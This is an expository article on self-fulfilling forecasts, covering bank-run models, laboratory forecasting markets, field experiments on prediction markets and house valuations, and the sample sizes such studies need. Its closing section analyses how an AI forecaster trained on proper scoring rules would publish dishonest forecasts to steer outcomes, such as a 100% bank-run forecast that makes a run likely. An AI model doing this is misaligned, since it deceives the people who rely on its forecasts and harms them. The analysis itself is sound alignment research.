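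Game theorists call an equilibrium strict if each person would do worse by switching alone. In a strict equilibrium, a slightly different belief about the others doesn't change anyone's best choice. For example, suppose withdrawing from a bank pays 1, while waiting pays 1.5 if the bank survives and nothing if it fails. (These payoffs are simpler than Diamond and Dybvig's.) Everyone knows the bank can survive withdrawals by up to 60% of its depositors. A published forecast that 0%, 3% or 59% will withdraw leads everyone to wait, and any forecast above 60% leads everyone to withdraw. The response curve is exactly level at both correct forecasts, 0% and 100%.

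The same reasoning applies to any game in which people choose between a few distinct options and the forecast tells them what the others will do. Every strict equilibrium is exactly insensitive. Games where people want to match each other's choices, such as driving on the same side of the road or using the same currency, usually have several strict equilibria, so the criterion isn't enough to select one.

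#### Choosing an equilibrium with private doubts

Global games select a single equilibrium by changing what people know. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced them in 1993, and other economists later applied them to bank runs. Each depositor receives a private estimate of the bank's strength, with a small error, instead of knowing it exactly. Withdrawing is best if the bank is very weak and waiting is best if it is very strong, whatever other depositors do. Depositors whose estimates are close to those extremes can predict what people with more extreme estimates will do, and this settles their own choice. The same reasoning then applies to depositors with less extreme estimates, until a single cut-off separates those who withdraw from those who wait.

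The payoffs above determine the cut-off. A depositor whose estimate is exactly at the cut-off doesn't know whether other people's estimates are higher or lower, and so considers every share of withdrawals from 0% to 100% equally likely. If the bank can survive withdrawals by a share s of depositors, waiting pays 1.5 with probability s, and withdrawing pays 1 for certain. The expected payoffs are equal at s = 2/3. When the errors in the estimates are very small, only banks that can't survive withdrawals by two-thirds of depositors suffer runs. The outcome now depends on a fact about the bank, as most people would want from a fundamental explanation.

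The response curve f doesn't determine this choice. When waiting pays 1.5, a bank that can survive 60% withdrawals falls below the cut-off and suffers a run. If waiting paid 3, the cut-off would be 1/3 and the same bank would be safe. In both cases, if everyone believes the forecast, depositors wait when it is below 60% and withdraw when it is above, so the flat stretches of f have the same slope and length. The cases differ only in how much a depositor gains by waiting, which f doesn't include.

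Global games are also hard to use for choosing among published forecasts. The argument for a single equilibrium requires private estimates that are precise enough relative to public information. A newspaper's forecast is public information, and if it is informative enough, several equilibria can return.

#### Deposit insurance

Diamond and Dybvig's own remedy was deposit insurance, which works directly on the response curve. A depositor who will get the money back in any case has no reason to withdraw because others do. Suppose the S-shaped curve describes the share of depositors who withdraw when none are insured, and that insured depositors never run. Insuring some of them lowers the curve in proportion:

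| Share insured | Calm forecast (slope) | Run forecast (slope) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.7% (0.07) | 99.3% (0.07) |
| 10% | 0.6% (0.06) | 88% (0.19) |
| 20% | 0.6% (0.06) | 72% (0.71) |
| 25% | 0.5% (0.05) | none |

Insuring a tenth of depositors is enough to break the tie, leaving only the calm forecast within 0.1 of level. If more than about 21% are insured, a forecast of a run can no longer come true. The criterion gives a sensible answer here because of the insurer's promise to pay.

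When everyone is insured, the curve is flat at zero, like the comet's. Nobody withdraws, whatever the newspaper publishes and even if it publishes nothing, and no bubble or sunspot is possible. But insured depositors also stop caring about the bank's loans, so the forecast of no run would be equally correct and insensitive if all the bank's borrowers had stopped paying.

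## Laboratory markets in which the experimenter sets the slope

Economists can seldom measure how strongly prices in a real market respond to forecasts, and they may disagree about the market's fundamental price. In a laboratory they can set both in advance. Researchers at the University of Amsterdam have run many small computerised markets in which a formula turns people's forecasts into prices. The slope of the formula determines how strongly the price responds, and the experiment shows whether people's forecasts bring the price to the fundamental price.

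### How the experiments work

Economists call this a learning-to-forecast experiment. In the standard version, six participants forecast the price in each round. A computer averages their forecasts, applies the formula, adds a small random shock and shows everyone the resulting price. The participants never trade. They advise imaginary investors or producers, whose trades the computer calculates, and earn money only for accuracy. A perfect forecast earns 1,300 points, the payment falls with the square of the error, and a miss of 7 or more earns nothing. Participants know roughly whether high forecasts push the price up or down, but they don't know the formula and can't see one another's forecasts.

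The share market in the last section, with its slope of about 0.95, is a market of this kind. Hommes and colleagues ran it with fourteen groups for 51 rounds. Each round's price depended on forecasts of the next round's price, so participants had to make those forecasts before they saw the current price. *Positive Expectations Feedback Experiments and Number Guessing Games* (Sonnemans and Tuinstra, 2008) reports that the price swung around its fundamental value in eleven groups, and that the swings shrank towards the end in only four of them. In two other groups the price moved slowly towards the fundamental value, and a typing error made the result unclear in the remaining group. When the researchers later removed the upper limit of 100 on forecasts, one group's price rose to almost 16 times its fundamental value.

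### Equal slopes with opposite signs

Earlier Amsterdam experiments had compared share markets with crop markets, but participants forecast share prices two rounds ahead and crop prices only one. The difference in results could have come from the horizon or from the sign of the slope. Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2004), in *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems*, removed this ambiguity with two markets that differed only in sign. If a is the average forecast, and the random shock is left out, the prices are

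crop market: p = 60 − (20/21)(a − 60)

share market: p = 60 + (20/21)(a − 60).

The crop market works like Guesnerie's wheat market, and the share market uses the pricing formula from the last section. The fundamental price is 60 in both, and the slope is about −0.95 in the crop market and 0.95 in the share market. Six groups forecast prices in the crop market and seven in the share market, each for 50 rounds. Most of the 78 participants were students.

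The insensitivity criterion doesn't distinguish these markets, because both fail any strict tolerance and their slopes are equal in size. Repeated forecasting doesn't distinguish them either if everyone forecasts the last price, since the distance from 60 then shrinks by about 5% a round in both. But if a group moves its forecast only halfway towards the last price each round, it removes about 98% of its error in the first round in the crop market and only about 2% in the share market.

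The crop prices fluctuated widely for a few rounds and then settled close to 60, in most groups well before round 10. Later mistakes by individual participants moved the price but never destabilised it. The share prices mostly swung slowly around 60. The swings tended to shrink, but two groups showed no clear sign of convergence. Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues conclude in the journal version, *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* (2009), that market behaviour depends largely on the sign of the response.

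The payments help explain the difference. If all six participants in the crop market forecast 64, the price is 56.2, so they miss by 7.8 and earn nothing. If all six in the share market forecast 70, the price is about 69.5, and each earns more than 99% of the maximum. Even a shared forecast of 200 would earn something. King and Mertens's missing error signal therefore affects participants' pay here. Participants in both markets earned close to the maximum. After allowing for personal characteristics, four of the seven share groups earned more than the crop groups, although the crop groups were much better at finding the fundamental price.

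Gradual adjustment predicts which market will do better, but it doesn't fully describe what people did. Both slopes are below 1, so both markets are E-stable and should eventually reach 60, with the sign of the slope affecting only how fast they get there. If people closed half the gap each round, about 30% of the original error would still remain in the share market after 50 rounds. Perhaps the experiment was too short, and Heemeijer and colleagues suspect that a longer one might have shown convergence.

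Sonnemans and Tuinstra describe another experiment that casts doubt on this. Participants wrote complete forecasting strategies for a share market, and a computer played them against one another. The price reached equilibrium within 50 rounds in only about 4% of the simulations. Within 1,000 rounds, it did so in 10% of the simulations that used the participants' first strategies and 40% of those that used their fourth.

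Gradual adjustment also can't explain why share prices overshoot. With a positive slope below 1, a group that moves part of the way towards the last price approaches 60 from one side without crossing it. The share prices crossed it repeatedly because people extrapolated trends. Suppose the price has just risen from 62 to 64 and everyone expects another rise of 2. Their forecasts of 66 produce a share price of 65.7, which seems to confirm the trend. In the crop market the same forecasts produce a price of 54.3, which gives participants a strong reason to stop extrapolating. *Evolutionary selection of expectations in positive and negative feedback markets* (Anufriev, Hommes and Philipse, 2011) bases its explanation of the experiment on this sort of selection, in which people move towards forecasting rules that have recently worked well.

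### Weaker positive slopes

A slope of 0.95 is close to 1, so the share markets don't show what happens when people face a milder positive response. Sonnemans and Tuinstra studied this with a well-known game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Everyone can guess correctly only if they all pick zero, and groups usually get close to that within four or five rounds. The share market has almost the same structure, with a slope of 20/21 instead of two-thirds. The guessing game also differs from it in that players know the rule and only the winner gets paid.

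To find out which difference mattered, the researchers ran three new versions of the share market with six groups each. Paying only the best forecaster in each round didn't produce convergence, and neither did also telling participants the exact formula. The prize may even have done harm, because 14 of the 36 participants in the first version and 18 of the 36 in the second submitted wildly misplaced forecasts at some point, often 999 or 1,000. In the third version, the researchers went back to paying for accuracy, kept the formula public and lowered the slope to two-thirds. All six groups converged very quickly to 60.

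The third version differed from each earlier version in the slope and in either the payment or the information. It's still hard to attribute the convergence to anything but the slope, since neither of the other changes had brought convergence at a slope of 0.95.

The second version also bears on Guesnerie's argument that people can reach a correct forecast by reasoning alone. Participants who knew the formula could have worked out that 60 was the only consistent price, but they would have needed many steps of reasoning. People making their first choice in a guessing game rarely use more than three. Starting from any shared guess, three steps remove about 70% of the distance to equilibrium when the slope is two-thirds, but only about 14% when it is 20/21.

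Sonnemans and Tuinstra found no significant difference in forecast errors among the versions in which people forecast one round ahead, even though prices were much closer to the fundamental value at the lower slope. A slope that low is unrealistic for a share held over a short period, because it requires an interest rate of 50% a round.

Adding builders to a housing market is a more natural way to lower the slope, because they supply more houses when expected prices are high. In *When Speculators Meet Constructors*, Bao and Hommes (2015) ran housing markets with a fundamental price of 60. The slope was 0.95 without builders, 0.86 with builders who responded weakly, and 0.71 with builders who responded more strongly. Participants again forecast two rounds ahead, some as advisers to investors and others as advisers to builders.

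All six markets with a slope of 0.71 settled within 3 points of 60 after 27 to 42 rounds and stayed there. None of the five markets at 0.86 or the four at 0.95 did. Over the whole experiment, the price was on average 5% away from the fundamental value at 0.71, 21% at 0.86 and 87% at 0.95. One market where the price reached about 800 raised the last average considerably, and the median deviation at 0.95 was 45%. Deviations were significantly smaller at 0.71 than at either of the other slopes, but the difference between 0.86 and 0.95 was not statistically significant.

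| Market | Slope | Groups | Did the price settle near 60? | Miss if everyone forecasts 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | −0.95 | 6 | yes, mostly before round 10 | 19.5 |
| Share, 50% interest | 0.67 | 6 | yes, very quickly | 3.3 |
| Housing, responsive builders | 0.71 | 6 | yes, in 27 to 42 rounds | 2.9 |
| Housing, less responsive builders | 0.86 | 5 | no | 1.4 |
| Housing, no builders | 0.95 | 4 | no | 0.5 |
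| Share, 5% interest | 0.95 | 7 | mostly not, though swings tended to shrink | 0.5 |

(The last column follows from the slopes and leaves out the random shocks.)

A tolerance of 0.1 would reject the fundamental price in all six rows, including the three where every group found it. The results track how far the slope lies below 1, which also determines the size of the miss. They don't track the steepness of the slope, since the crop market has one of the steepest slopes and some of the best results.

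Bao and Hommes suggest that a positive slope must be about 0.7 or less for prices to converge. The evidence for a limit exactly there is weak. Their experiment had no slopes between 0.71 and 0.86, and Sonnemans and Tuinstra cite a guessing game with a slope of 0.9 whose results resembled those of other guessing games. The experiment's design clearly affects convergence too. Prices took much longer to converge at a slope of 0.71 than at 0.67, and such a small difference in slope is unlikely to be the whole reason. In the 0.67 market, participants knew the formula and had to forecast only one round ahead.

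#### How trend-following and the slope combine

The failure to converge at a slope of 0.86 is surprising if people learn in any simple way. If everyone forecast the last price, then without random shocks an initial error of 10 points would fall below 3 in eight rounds. Yet the average distance from 60 over the 50 rounds was nearly 13 points.

Trend-following can account for this. Let xₜ be the price's distance from 60 in round t, and suppose everyone forecasts the last price plus g times its last change. Without shocks, the distance follows

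xₜ = f′[(1 + g)xₜ₋₁ − g·xₜ₋₂].

For positive slopes below 1, swings die away if f′g is less than 1 and grow if it is more. The market therefore stays stable if people extrapolate with a g of up to 1.05 when the slope is 0.95, up to 1.17 when it is 0.86, and up to 1.4 when it is 0.71. If g is 1.2, the first two markets are unstable and the third is stable, even though people forecast the same way in all three.

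Bao and Hommes estimated g for each participant. Among the statistically significant estimates, the median was 1.28 at a slope of 0.95, which is above the limit, and 1.38 at a slope of 0.71, which is just below it. Participants in the stable market extrapolated about as strongly as those in the unstable one, which suggests that the lower slope kept the price stable. The middle market fits this explanation less well. Its median was only 0.52, far below the limit, though a trend rule described just 26 of its 50 participants. People may also have changed how they forecast, because in a fitted model where they switch between several rules, the average weight on the strongest trend rule fell from 40% to 31% and then 25% as the slope fell. The published version, *When speculators meet suppliers* (Bao and Hommes, 2019), attributes the bubbles in markets without builders to speculators who all follow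 trends.

### Larger groups, real trading and language models

Bao, Hennequin and colleagues tested whether bubbles also form in markets with more than six people, using groups of 21 to 32. Large bubbles appeared in six of the seven markets, and faster than in the small groups. Individual mistakes did not cancel out because the participants again coordinated on following the trend.

Errors did not cancel in the small groups either. Heemeijer and colleagues split each group's squared errors into two parts, one due to disagreement among its members and the other due to the error of their average forecast. When they left out the early rounds and obvious slips, the second part averaged more than 60% of the total in both the crop and share markets. The participants had converged on similar errors without seeing one another's forecasts.

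The criterion should measure sensitivity as the price's response to a forecast that everyone shares. When six people forecast and the slope is 0.95, a one-point change in one person's forecast moves the price by only 0.16 points. With 21 people, it moves the price by 0.05 points, which would pass a tolerance of 0.1. A market can therefore be insensitive to every individual forecast and still have bubbles, because people change their forecasts together. A single published number would directly produce a shared forecast if everyone believed it, but the laboratory markets don't show how many people would.

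Bao, Hommes and Makarewicz, in *Bubble Formation and (In)efficient Markets in Learning-to-Forecast and Optimise Experiments*, compared participants who submitted forecasts, chose how much to buy or sell, or did both. Prices departed from the fundamental value in all three cases, but by more when participants made trading decisions, and prices in some bubbles reached three times that value. The standard design, in which a computer turns forecasts into sensible trades, may therefore make markets look calmer than they would be if people traded for themselves.

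*Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (May 2025) replaces the human participants with language models. Each model's decisions affect the price, which the other models see before their next decisions. The models did not strictly follow rational expectations. They reproduced the broad contrast between markets with positive and negative slopes when given a memory of the last three rounds and a setting that made their answers more variable. The models behaved more alike than people do, which could matter a great deal in a market with a slope near 1, because when forecasters there make the same mistake, the price moves to match it. Newer models may forecast differently.

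The contrast between the two signs thus doesn't seem to depend on anything peculiar to human psychology. But the models were trained on a lot of text about markets and bubbles, perhaps including these experiments, so they don't provide the independent check that a new group of people would.

### Announcements that carry no information

In all of these markets the response is a straight line with one fixed point, so the experiments can show whether people reach the correct forecast but not which they would choose if there were several. Sunspot experiments, in which an irrelevant public signal might guide people's expectations, come closer to testing that choice.

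Ramon Marimon, Stephen Spear and Shyam Sunder (1993), in *Expectationally Driven Market Volatility*, studied a laboratory economy where prices could follow such a signal. Cycles driven by expectations alone appeared only after participants had experienced a series of real shocks that made prices move in a cycle. Participants seem to have needed a real reason to associate the signal with prices before they would follow it when that reason was gone.

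In *Sunspots in the Laboratory* (2005), John Duffy and Eric Fisher used public announcements whose wording suggested high or low prices. The announcements always influenced prices when traders submitted their orders without seeing anyone else's, and so had little other information about what others would do. When traders could watch bids and sales as they happened, the announcements sometimes had no effect. The announcements also influenced prices only if traders had a common understanding of what the words meant.

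*Are Sunspots Learnable?* (2020), by Jasmina Arifovic, George Evans and Olena Kostyshyna, reports the experiment closest to the newspaper's bank. Participants ran firms that were more productive when other firms employed more people. Employment could settle at a low, middle or high level, but only the low and high levels were E-stable. Random announcements pointed to high or low employment. Some groups learned to follow them and moved between the low and high levels, whether the researchers paid them for profits or for accurate forecasts. Other groups appeared to settle at one level.

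When a group followed the announcements, the forecast of high employment was correct after one announcement and the forecast of low employment was correct after the other, although the firms hadn't changed. The slope at each level isn't enough to predict this, because the announcements moved expectations all the way from one level to the other. E-stability guarantees only that the slopes at the outer levels are below 1, so the experiment doesn't show whether people are more likely to settle on the correct forecast with the flatter slope.

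## Field measurements of how outcomes respond to a published number

Outside the laboratory nobody sets the slope, so researchers have to measure it. To do this, they need the published number to change for a reason unrelated to the event. Comparing the outcomes of high and low forecasts isn't enough, because a good forecaster publishes a high number when the event is already likely. Some researchers have changed the number themselves by casting random votes, placing random bets or falsifying download counts. Others have used sudden changes that a company made to its own algorithm.

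These studies have found some strong responses, but mostly in later ratings, asking prices and market prices. They provide much less evidence about the events that forecasts describe.

### Votes and download counts

A comment's score on a discussion site is a rough forecast of whether the next reader will like it. Sinan Aral told MIT News that ordinary data can't show how much the score influences readers, because a high score may come from a good comment or from early votes that attracted more votes. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, separated the two by giving randomly chosen comments on a news site one false vote, positive or negative, and comparing them with comments they left alone. The five-month experiment tracked 101,281 comments, according to UPI (2013).

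A fake upvote made a positive rating 32% more likely, and the comment's final rating was 25% higher on average. After a fake downvote, readers tended to correct the score. Outcomes therefore seem to follow the number upwards but not downwards, which puts a kink in the response curve at the score a comment would otherwise have had. The curve has no single slope there, and someone who tested only downward changes could wrongly conclude that the outcome was insensitive.

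The 25% isn't a slope either, because the number of points each false vote adds depends on the score the comment would otherwise have ended with. A 25% increase is half a point if that score is 2 and five points if it is 20.

Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger ran a similar experiment on Reddit. According to Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit*, their program randomly upvoted, downvoted or left alone each of 93,019 posts, then recorded the scores four days later. A single vote again had a large effect.

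Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, made a much bigger change. They built an online music market for 12,207 participants, who could see how often others had downloaded each song. They then inverted the popularity ranking, giving the most popular song the count of the least popular one, and so on through the list. For most songs the false popularity became real, but the very best songs recovered. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how such a recovery can happen when some people ignore the counts and choose what they like best. Their choices raise the better song's count, which leads others to choose it too. Since Salganik and Watts changed every count at once and by different amounts, their experiment doesn't give a slope for any one song.

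In all these studies, the outcome is itself a measure of popularity. A false vote changes how people rate a comment without changing the comment.

### Prices in prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if an event happens, and the share price is a public estimate of the event's probability. Politicians have sometimes bet on themselves to make their victory look more likely. If voters follow the market, such a bet could affect the election as well as the price.

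Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested how long a false price lasts. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they placed bets on Manifold, a site whose users traded in a currency they could convert into charitable donations. They raised the price by 5 percentage points in about a third of the 817 markets, lowered it by 5 points in another third, and left the rest alone. The price gap between the raised and lowered markets shrank from 10 points to 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

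The false prices faded faster in markets with more traders. In markets with at least the median number of traders, prices reversed 33% of the change within a week, compared with 17% in the others. On questions that also appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, prices reversed 47% of the change, compared with 23% on other questions. That difference is only weakly significant, but it makes sense if people rely less on a price when they can check it against another forecast.

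A false price can last even if traders don't believe it. In Rasooly and Rozzi's basic simulation, 11 traders keep their original opinions whatever the price does, yet the price recovers only about 40% of the way, because traders who dislike risk and have limited money bet too little to reverse the whole change. If the traders adopt the market price as their own opinion, the price doesn't recover at all. The real markets could have had either kind of trader, or a mixture.

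A smaller experiment in 110 markets, using a currency that traders could exchange for dollars, also found a partial recovery. By contrast, Rasooly and Rozzi report that when Colin Camerer placed random bets on racehorses in the 1990s, the effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. But he cancelled his bets after about 12 minutes, whereas the Manifold bets stayed in place.

These results all concern prices, and the only evidence about the events themselves comes from 46 Manifold markets that had settled within 60 days. Most of them should by then have had a price close to 0% or 100%. Their average price was 8.6 points higher in the raised markets than in the lowered ones, with a standard error of 18.3 points. Dividing by the original 10-point gap gives a slope of 0.86, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2.7 to 4.4. This range includes the comet's slope of zero and all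 three slopes of the newspaper's bank, so the experiment can't show whether the false prices changed any events.

### Automated house valuations

Zillow, an American property website, publishes an estimate of the market value of about 104 million homes, called the Zestimate. In *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, Fu, Jin and Liu (2023) followed about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh for two years. Zillow changed its algorithm in April, June and October 2019, which suddenly altered most valuations even though the homes were the same. The researchers compared prices around these dates, assuming that buyers and sellers didn't change how they valued bedrooms or floor space at the same time and in the same way as the algorithm.

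When the valuation before listing was 1% higher, sellers asked for 0.733% more. The effect was 0.579% when the researchers used only homes listed within about a month of an algorithm change. Once a home was on the market, a 1% higher valuation raised its sale price by 0.081% if the asking price stayed the same. (As with odds, measuring in percentages doesn't change the slope at a correct forecast.)

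The estimate of 0.081 is below a tolerance of 0.1, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.005 to 0.157. It also leaves out any effect the earlier valuation has on the sale price through the asking price. In the same data, a 1% higher asking price goes with a 0.939% higher sale price. If the asking price caused all of that difference, a 1% higher valuation before listing would raise the sale price by about 0.7%. The true effect is probably smaller, since attractive homes have both higher asking prices and higher sale prices. So whether a home's sale price counts as insensitive may depend on whether Zillow publishes the valuation before or after the home is listed.

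These estimates also compare each home with others in the same city at the same time, so they can't measure the effect of Zillow raising every valuation by 1%. A city-wide rise in prices wouldn't appear as a difference between homes. Buyers who think a house is overpriced can compare it with the house next door, but this helps less if that house's valuation has risen too.

Fu and colleagues were mainly worried that errors might spread, since the algorithm uses asking and sale prices to value similar homes. They simulated 10,000 homes and raised the valuations by an average of 20%. Prices returned to normal after about 60 simulated weeks, largely because each price responded less than one-for-one to the change before it. The start of the pandemic emergency in March 2020 pushed some neighbourhoods in opposite directions, and the differences between them also faded within a few months. These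 results are evidence that prices are stable under repeated forecasting, but asking prices are still highly sensitive to the valuation.

*Algorithmic Outputs as Information Source* (Yu, 2020) examined 120,482 sales in the Philadelphia area and also found that sale prices respond to accidental changes in the Zestimate. Buyers and sellers relied on the Zestimate more when their private information made it harder to agree. It seems to have helped them coordinate, in which case the slope of sale price against Zestimate would depend on how much they disagreed beforehand.

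NYU Stern's *Zillow’s Zestimate* summarises a study of 4,027 Pittsburgh listings, in which overvaluations could lengthen the time a home took to sell and undervaluations could reduce its price. Someone who looked only at sale prices could miss the effect of an overvaluation.

### The order of search results

Search engines predict what users will want and put the most promising results first. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An Engine Not a Camera*, tested the effect of that order with a browser extension that rearranged results at random. They used tens of thousands of clicks to estimate how far a search engine can steer its users by changing its algorithm, which they call performative power.

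*Performative Power* (2022) gives an example from search advertising, based on an observational study by Narayanan and Kalyanam. Showing an advertisement in the top position instead of the second adds 0.48 clicks per hundred views to a base of about 2.33, an increase of 21%.

This figure measures the effect of a change in position, not a change in a forecast, so it can't be compared directly with a tolerance on the slope. Suppose a search engine orders two advertisements by their predicted click rates. A small change in a prediction has no effect unless it reverses the order. If raising one prediction by 0.01 percentage points is just enough to reverse the order, that advertisement's actual click rate rises by 0.48 points, 48 times the change in the prediction. Experiments on rankings measure the size of such jumps, and the slope between jumps may be zero.

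### From an average response to a slope

| Published number | Outcome | Response per unit of change |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-market price | Market price after 7 days | 0.75 |
| Prediction-market price | Market price after 60 days | 0.56 |
| Prediction-market price | The event (46 settled markets) | 0.86 (interval −2.7 to 4.4) |
| House valuation before listing | Asking price | 0.73 |
| House valuation after listing | Sale price, with asking price fixed | 0.08 (interval 0.005 to 0.157) |

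Even the precise figures in this table are not quite the slopes that the insensitivity criterion needs. If an experimenter changes a forecast from p to p + δ, the measured response is

[f(p + δ) − f(p)]/δ.

The measured response is the average slope between the two forecasts, which can differ greatly from the slope at p. For the earlier curve f(p) = 0.5 + 1000(p − 0.5)³, the slope at 50% is zero, but the average slope between 50% and 55% is 2.5.

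The difference is largest for curves with steps, as in the earlier example of a government that prevents outbreaks by imposing social distancing whenever the forecast is above 50%. If the forecasts for many such epidemics are spread evenly from 0 to 100% and a researcher raises them all by 5 points, about one in twenty crosses the cut-off. The outbreak rate falls by about 5 points, so the measured response is about −1, although the slope is zero at every forecast except the cut-off itself.

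Field experiments also average over different events. If half the events have a slope of 0.8 and the other half a slope of −0.8, the average is zero, and a study could find no response even though every event is sensitive to its forecast. Splitting the sample, as Rasooly and Rozzi did by number of traders, helps if the researcher can guess which events respond similarly.

The published number may also not have been a fixed point. For the newspaper's bank, a forecast of 30% is wrong, and the slope there is 1.0. An experiment that changed the forecast from 30% to 31% would measure that slope accurately but wouldn't show that the slope is only 0.4 at the correct forecast of 10%. Real published numbers can be wrong as well. In Fu and colleagues' Pittsburgh data, the average valuation before listing was about $223,000 and the average sale price was about $235,000, though the second figure leaves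 out homes that didn't sell.

A response near zero also doesn't show that a forecast was right. Someone who gives a comet a 50% chance of returning has no effect on it and is still badly wrong. Experimenters therefore have to compare the groups to measure the response, and also compare the unaltered forecasts with their outcomes to see whether those forecasts were correct.

### How many events an experiment needs

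Suppose the correct forecast for each of many similar events is 50%, and the slope is 0.1. A researcher publishes 50% for one group and 55% for the other, so the event happens in 50% of cases in the first group and 50.5% in the second. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of events needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.5 × 0.5 + 0.505 × 0.495]/0.005² ≈ 157,000.

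The bracket adds the variances of the two outcomes, and the denominator is the square of the difference between their probabilities. Halving the change in the forecast therefore roughly quadruples the number of events. Larger changes are much cheaper to study:

| Change from a forecast of 50% | Effect if the slope is 0.1 | Events needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.1 points | 3,900,000 |
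| 5 points | 0.5 points | 157,000 |
| 10 points | 1 point | 39,000 |
| 20 points | 2 points | 9,800 |
| 40 points | 4 points | 2,400 |

However, a 40-point change measures the average slope over nearly half the scale. The experiment is feasible only if the researcher gives up information about small changes, which the criterion concerns. Fewer events are needed when their probabilities are further from 50%, because their outcomes vary less. At the same slope, testing the effect of raising a correct forecast from 10% to 15% would require about 58,000 events per group.

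Pushing some forecasts up and others down, as Rasooly and Rozzi did, doubles the gap between the groups' forecasts without increasing the maximum error. Even so, if all 817 of their events had been close to 50% and had settled, each group would have contained about 272 events. That is enough to detect a slope of about 1.2 or more, but far too few to detect a slope of 0.1. They chose their sample size to study prices, and it was ample for that purpose.

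Showing that a slope is small takes more data than detecting one at the edge of the tolerance, because the researcher has to rule out slopes above 0.1 and below −0.1, and failing to find an effect doesn't do that. With 5-point changes around 50%, a standard equivalence test would need about 171,000 events per group if the true slope were zero and about 495,000 if it were 0.05.

House prices are easier to study than events that either happen or don't, because a home's features already predict most of the variation in its price. Fu and colleagues estimated the response at 0.081 from only 1,059 sales. A study with the same design that found the same figure would need about 12,000 sales to rule out a response above 0.1 at the 5% level. Zillow could plausibly collect that many.

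Field measurements of this kind don't work for a single event. If a newspaper publishes a 10% risk of a run on a particular bank next week, nobody can observe what would have happened to the same bank in the same week after a forecast of 11%. Showing different numbers to different depositors and counting withdrawals might give the newspaper thousands of cases, but it would measure how people respond to a number that only some of them have seen. The response to a public forecast can differ, because a depositor who knows that everyone has read the same warning has an extra reason to withdraw.

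Evidence from other banks helps only if their depositors would react in the same way, which is an assumption about behaviour. Experiments therefore can't prove that a one-off outcome is insensitive to its forecast. That claim has to rest on a model of who will see the number and what they will do, whether an economist builds the model or an AI predictor itself estimates how much the outcome would change with the forecast.

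## Insensitivity as a rule for AI predictors

Developers usually train a forecasting system by scoring its forecasts, and the standard scores reward honest forecasts only if the forecasts don't affect the outcomes. If they do affect them, a system that maximises its score will generally publish a forecast that differs from its own estimate, and the size of the difference depends on the slope of the response function. A system that publishes only correct forecasts avoids this problem, but it still has to choose when several forecasts are correct.

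### How a score rewards influence

Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability p for an event whose actual probability is q. A scoring rule assigns a score that depends on p and on whether the event happens, and S(p, q) is the expected score. The rule is proper if no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, p = q, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. The quadratic rule, for example, assigns a score of 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

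Oesterheld and colleagues build on a theorem from 2007 by the statisticians Gneiting and Raftery. For an event that either happens or doesn't, it implies that every smooth strictly proper rule has the form

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p),

where G is a strictly convex function and g is its derivative, G′. G(p) is the expected score of an honest forecaster when the event's probability is p. For the quadratic rule, G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p), which is lowest at 50% and highest at 0% and 100%, and g(p) = 2p − 1. Honest forecasters therefore earn more on predictable events. This does no harm if they can't make events more predictable.

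If the forecast does affect the event, q becomes f(p) and the expected score is V(p) = G(p) + g(p)(f(p) − p). Differentiating gives

V′(p) = g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)f′(p).

The first term rewards moving the forecast towards the truth, and the second rewards moving the truth in a direction that raises the score. At a fixed point p*, the forecast equals the truth, so the first term is zero and the expected score changes at the rate g(p*)f′(p*). If p* is strictly between 0 and 1, honesty can therefore maximise the expected score only if the slope f′(p*) or g(p*) is zero. Under the quadratic rule, g is zero only at 50%.

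Suppose the response is a straight line with slope a and a fixed point at 30%, so f(p) = 0.3 + a(p − 0.3). For slopes below 0.5, setting V′(p) to zero under the quadratic rule gives a best report of (0.3 − 0.8a)/(1 − 2a). If this is negative, the best report is 0%.

| Slope | Best report | Resulting probability | Expected score of best report | Expected score of honest report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
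| 0 | 30% | 30% | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 27.5% | 29.75% | 0.7905 | 0.79 |
| 0.4 | 0% | 18% | 0.82 | 0.79 |

At a slope of 0.1, the forecaster understates the risk by 2.25 points and gains almost nothing by it. At 0.4, the best report is 0%, although the event then happens 18% of the time. At −0.1, the best report is 31.7%, because a higher forecast makes this unlikely event less likely.

In the example of the newspaper and the bank, honest forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected score of 0.91 under the quadratic rule. If the newspaper's AI publishes 100% instead, the probability of a run is 94.6% and the expected score is 0.946, the highest available. An AI that maximised its expected score would therefore publish 100%, even though that forecast makes a run very likely.

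A slope of zero doesn't guarantee honesty either. It only ensures that a very small lie doesn't raise the expected score to first order, and a large lie may still raise it. In the earlier strike example with r = 2, the 50% forecast is correct and exactly insensitive, with an expected score of 0.75. A forecast of 0% is also correct and has an expected score of 1, because nobody prepares and no strike occurs. A score-maximising AI would publish 0%, and although most people would welcome the result, the AI would choose it only because it is easy to predict.

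### How large the distortion is

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that score-maximising forecasts are almost never honest. Their theorem covers any twice-differentiable strictly proper rule and all forecasts strictly between 0 and 1. It uses their result, described earlier, that a smooth random response function almost never has a slope of zero at a fixed point. They also show that a weak response does not guarantee honesty. For every strictly proper rule and every fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, they can construct a response function that has no other fixed point and a slope that stays below 1, but under which a false report has a higher expected score than the true one.

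The distortion is limited, however. At a score-maximising forecast strictly between 0 and 1, V′(p) is zero, so

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p).

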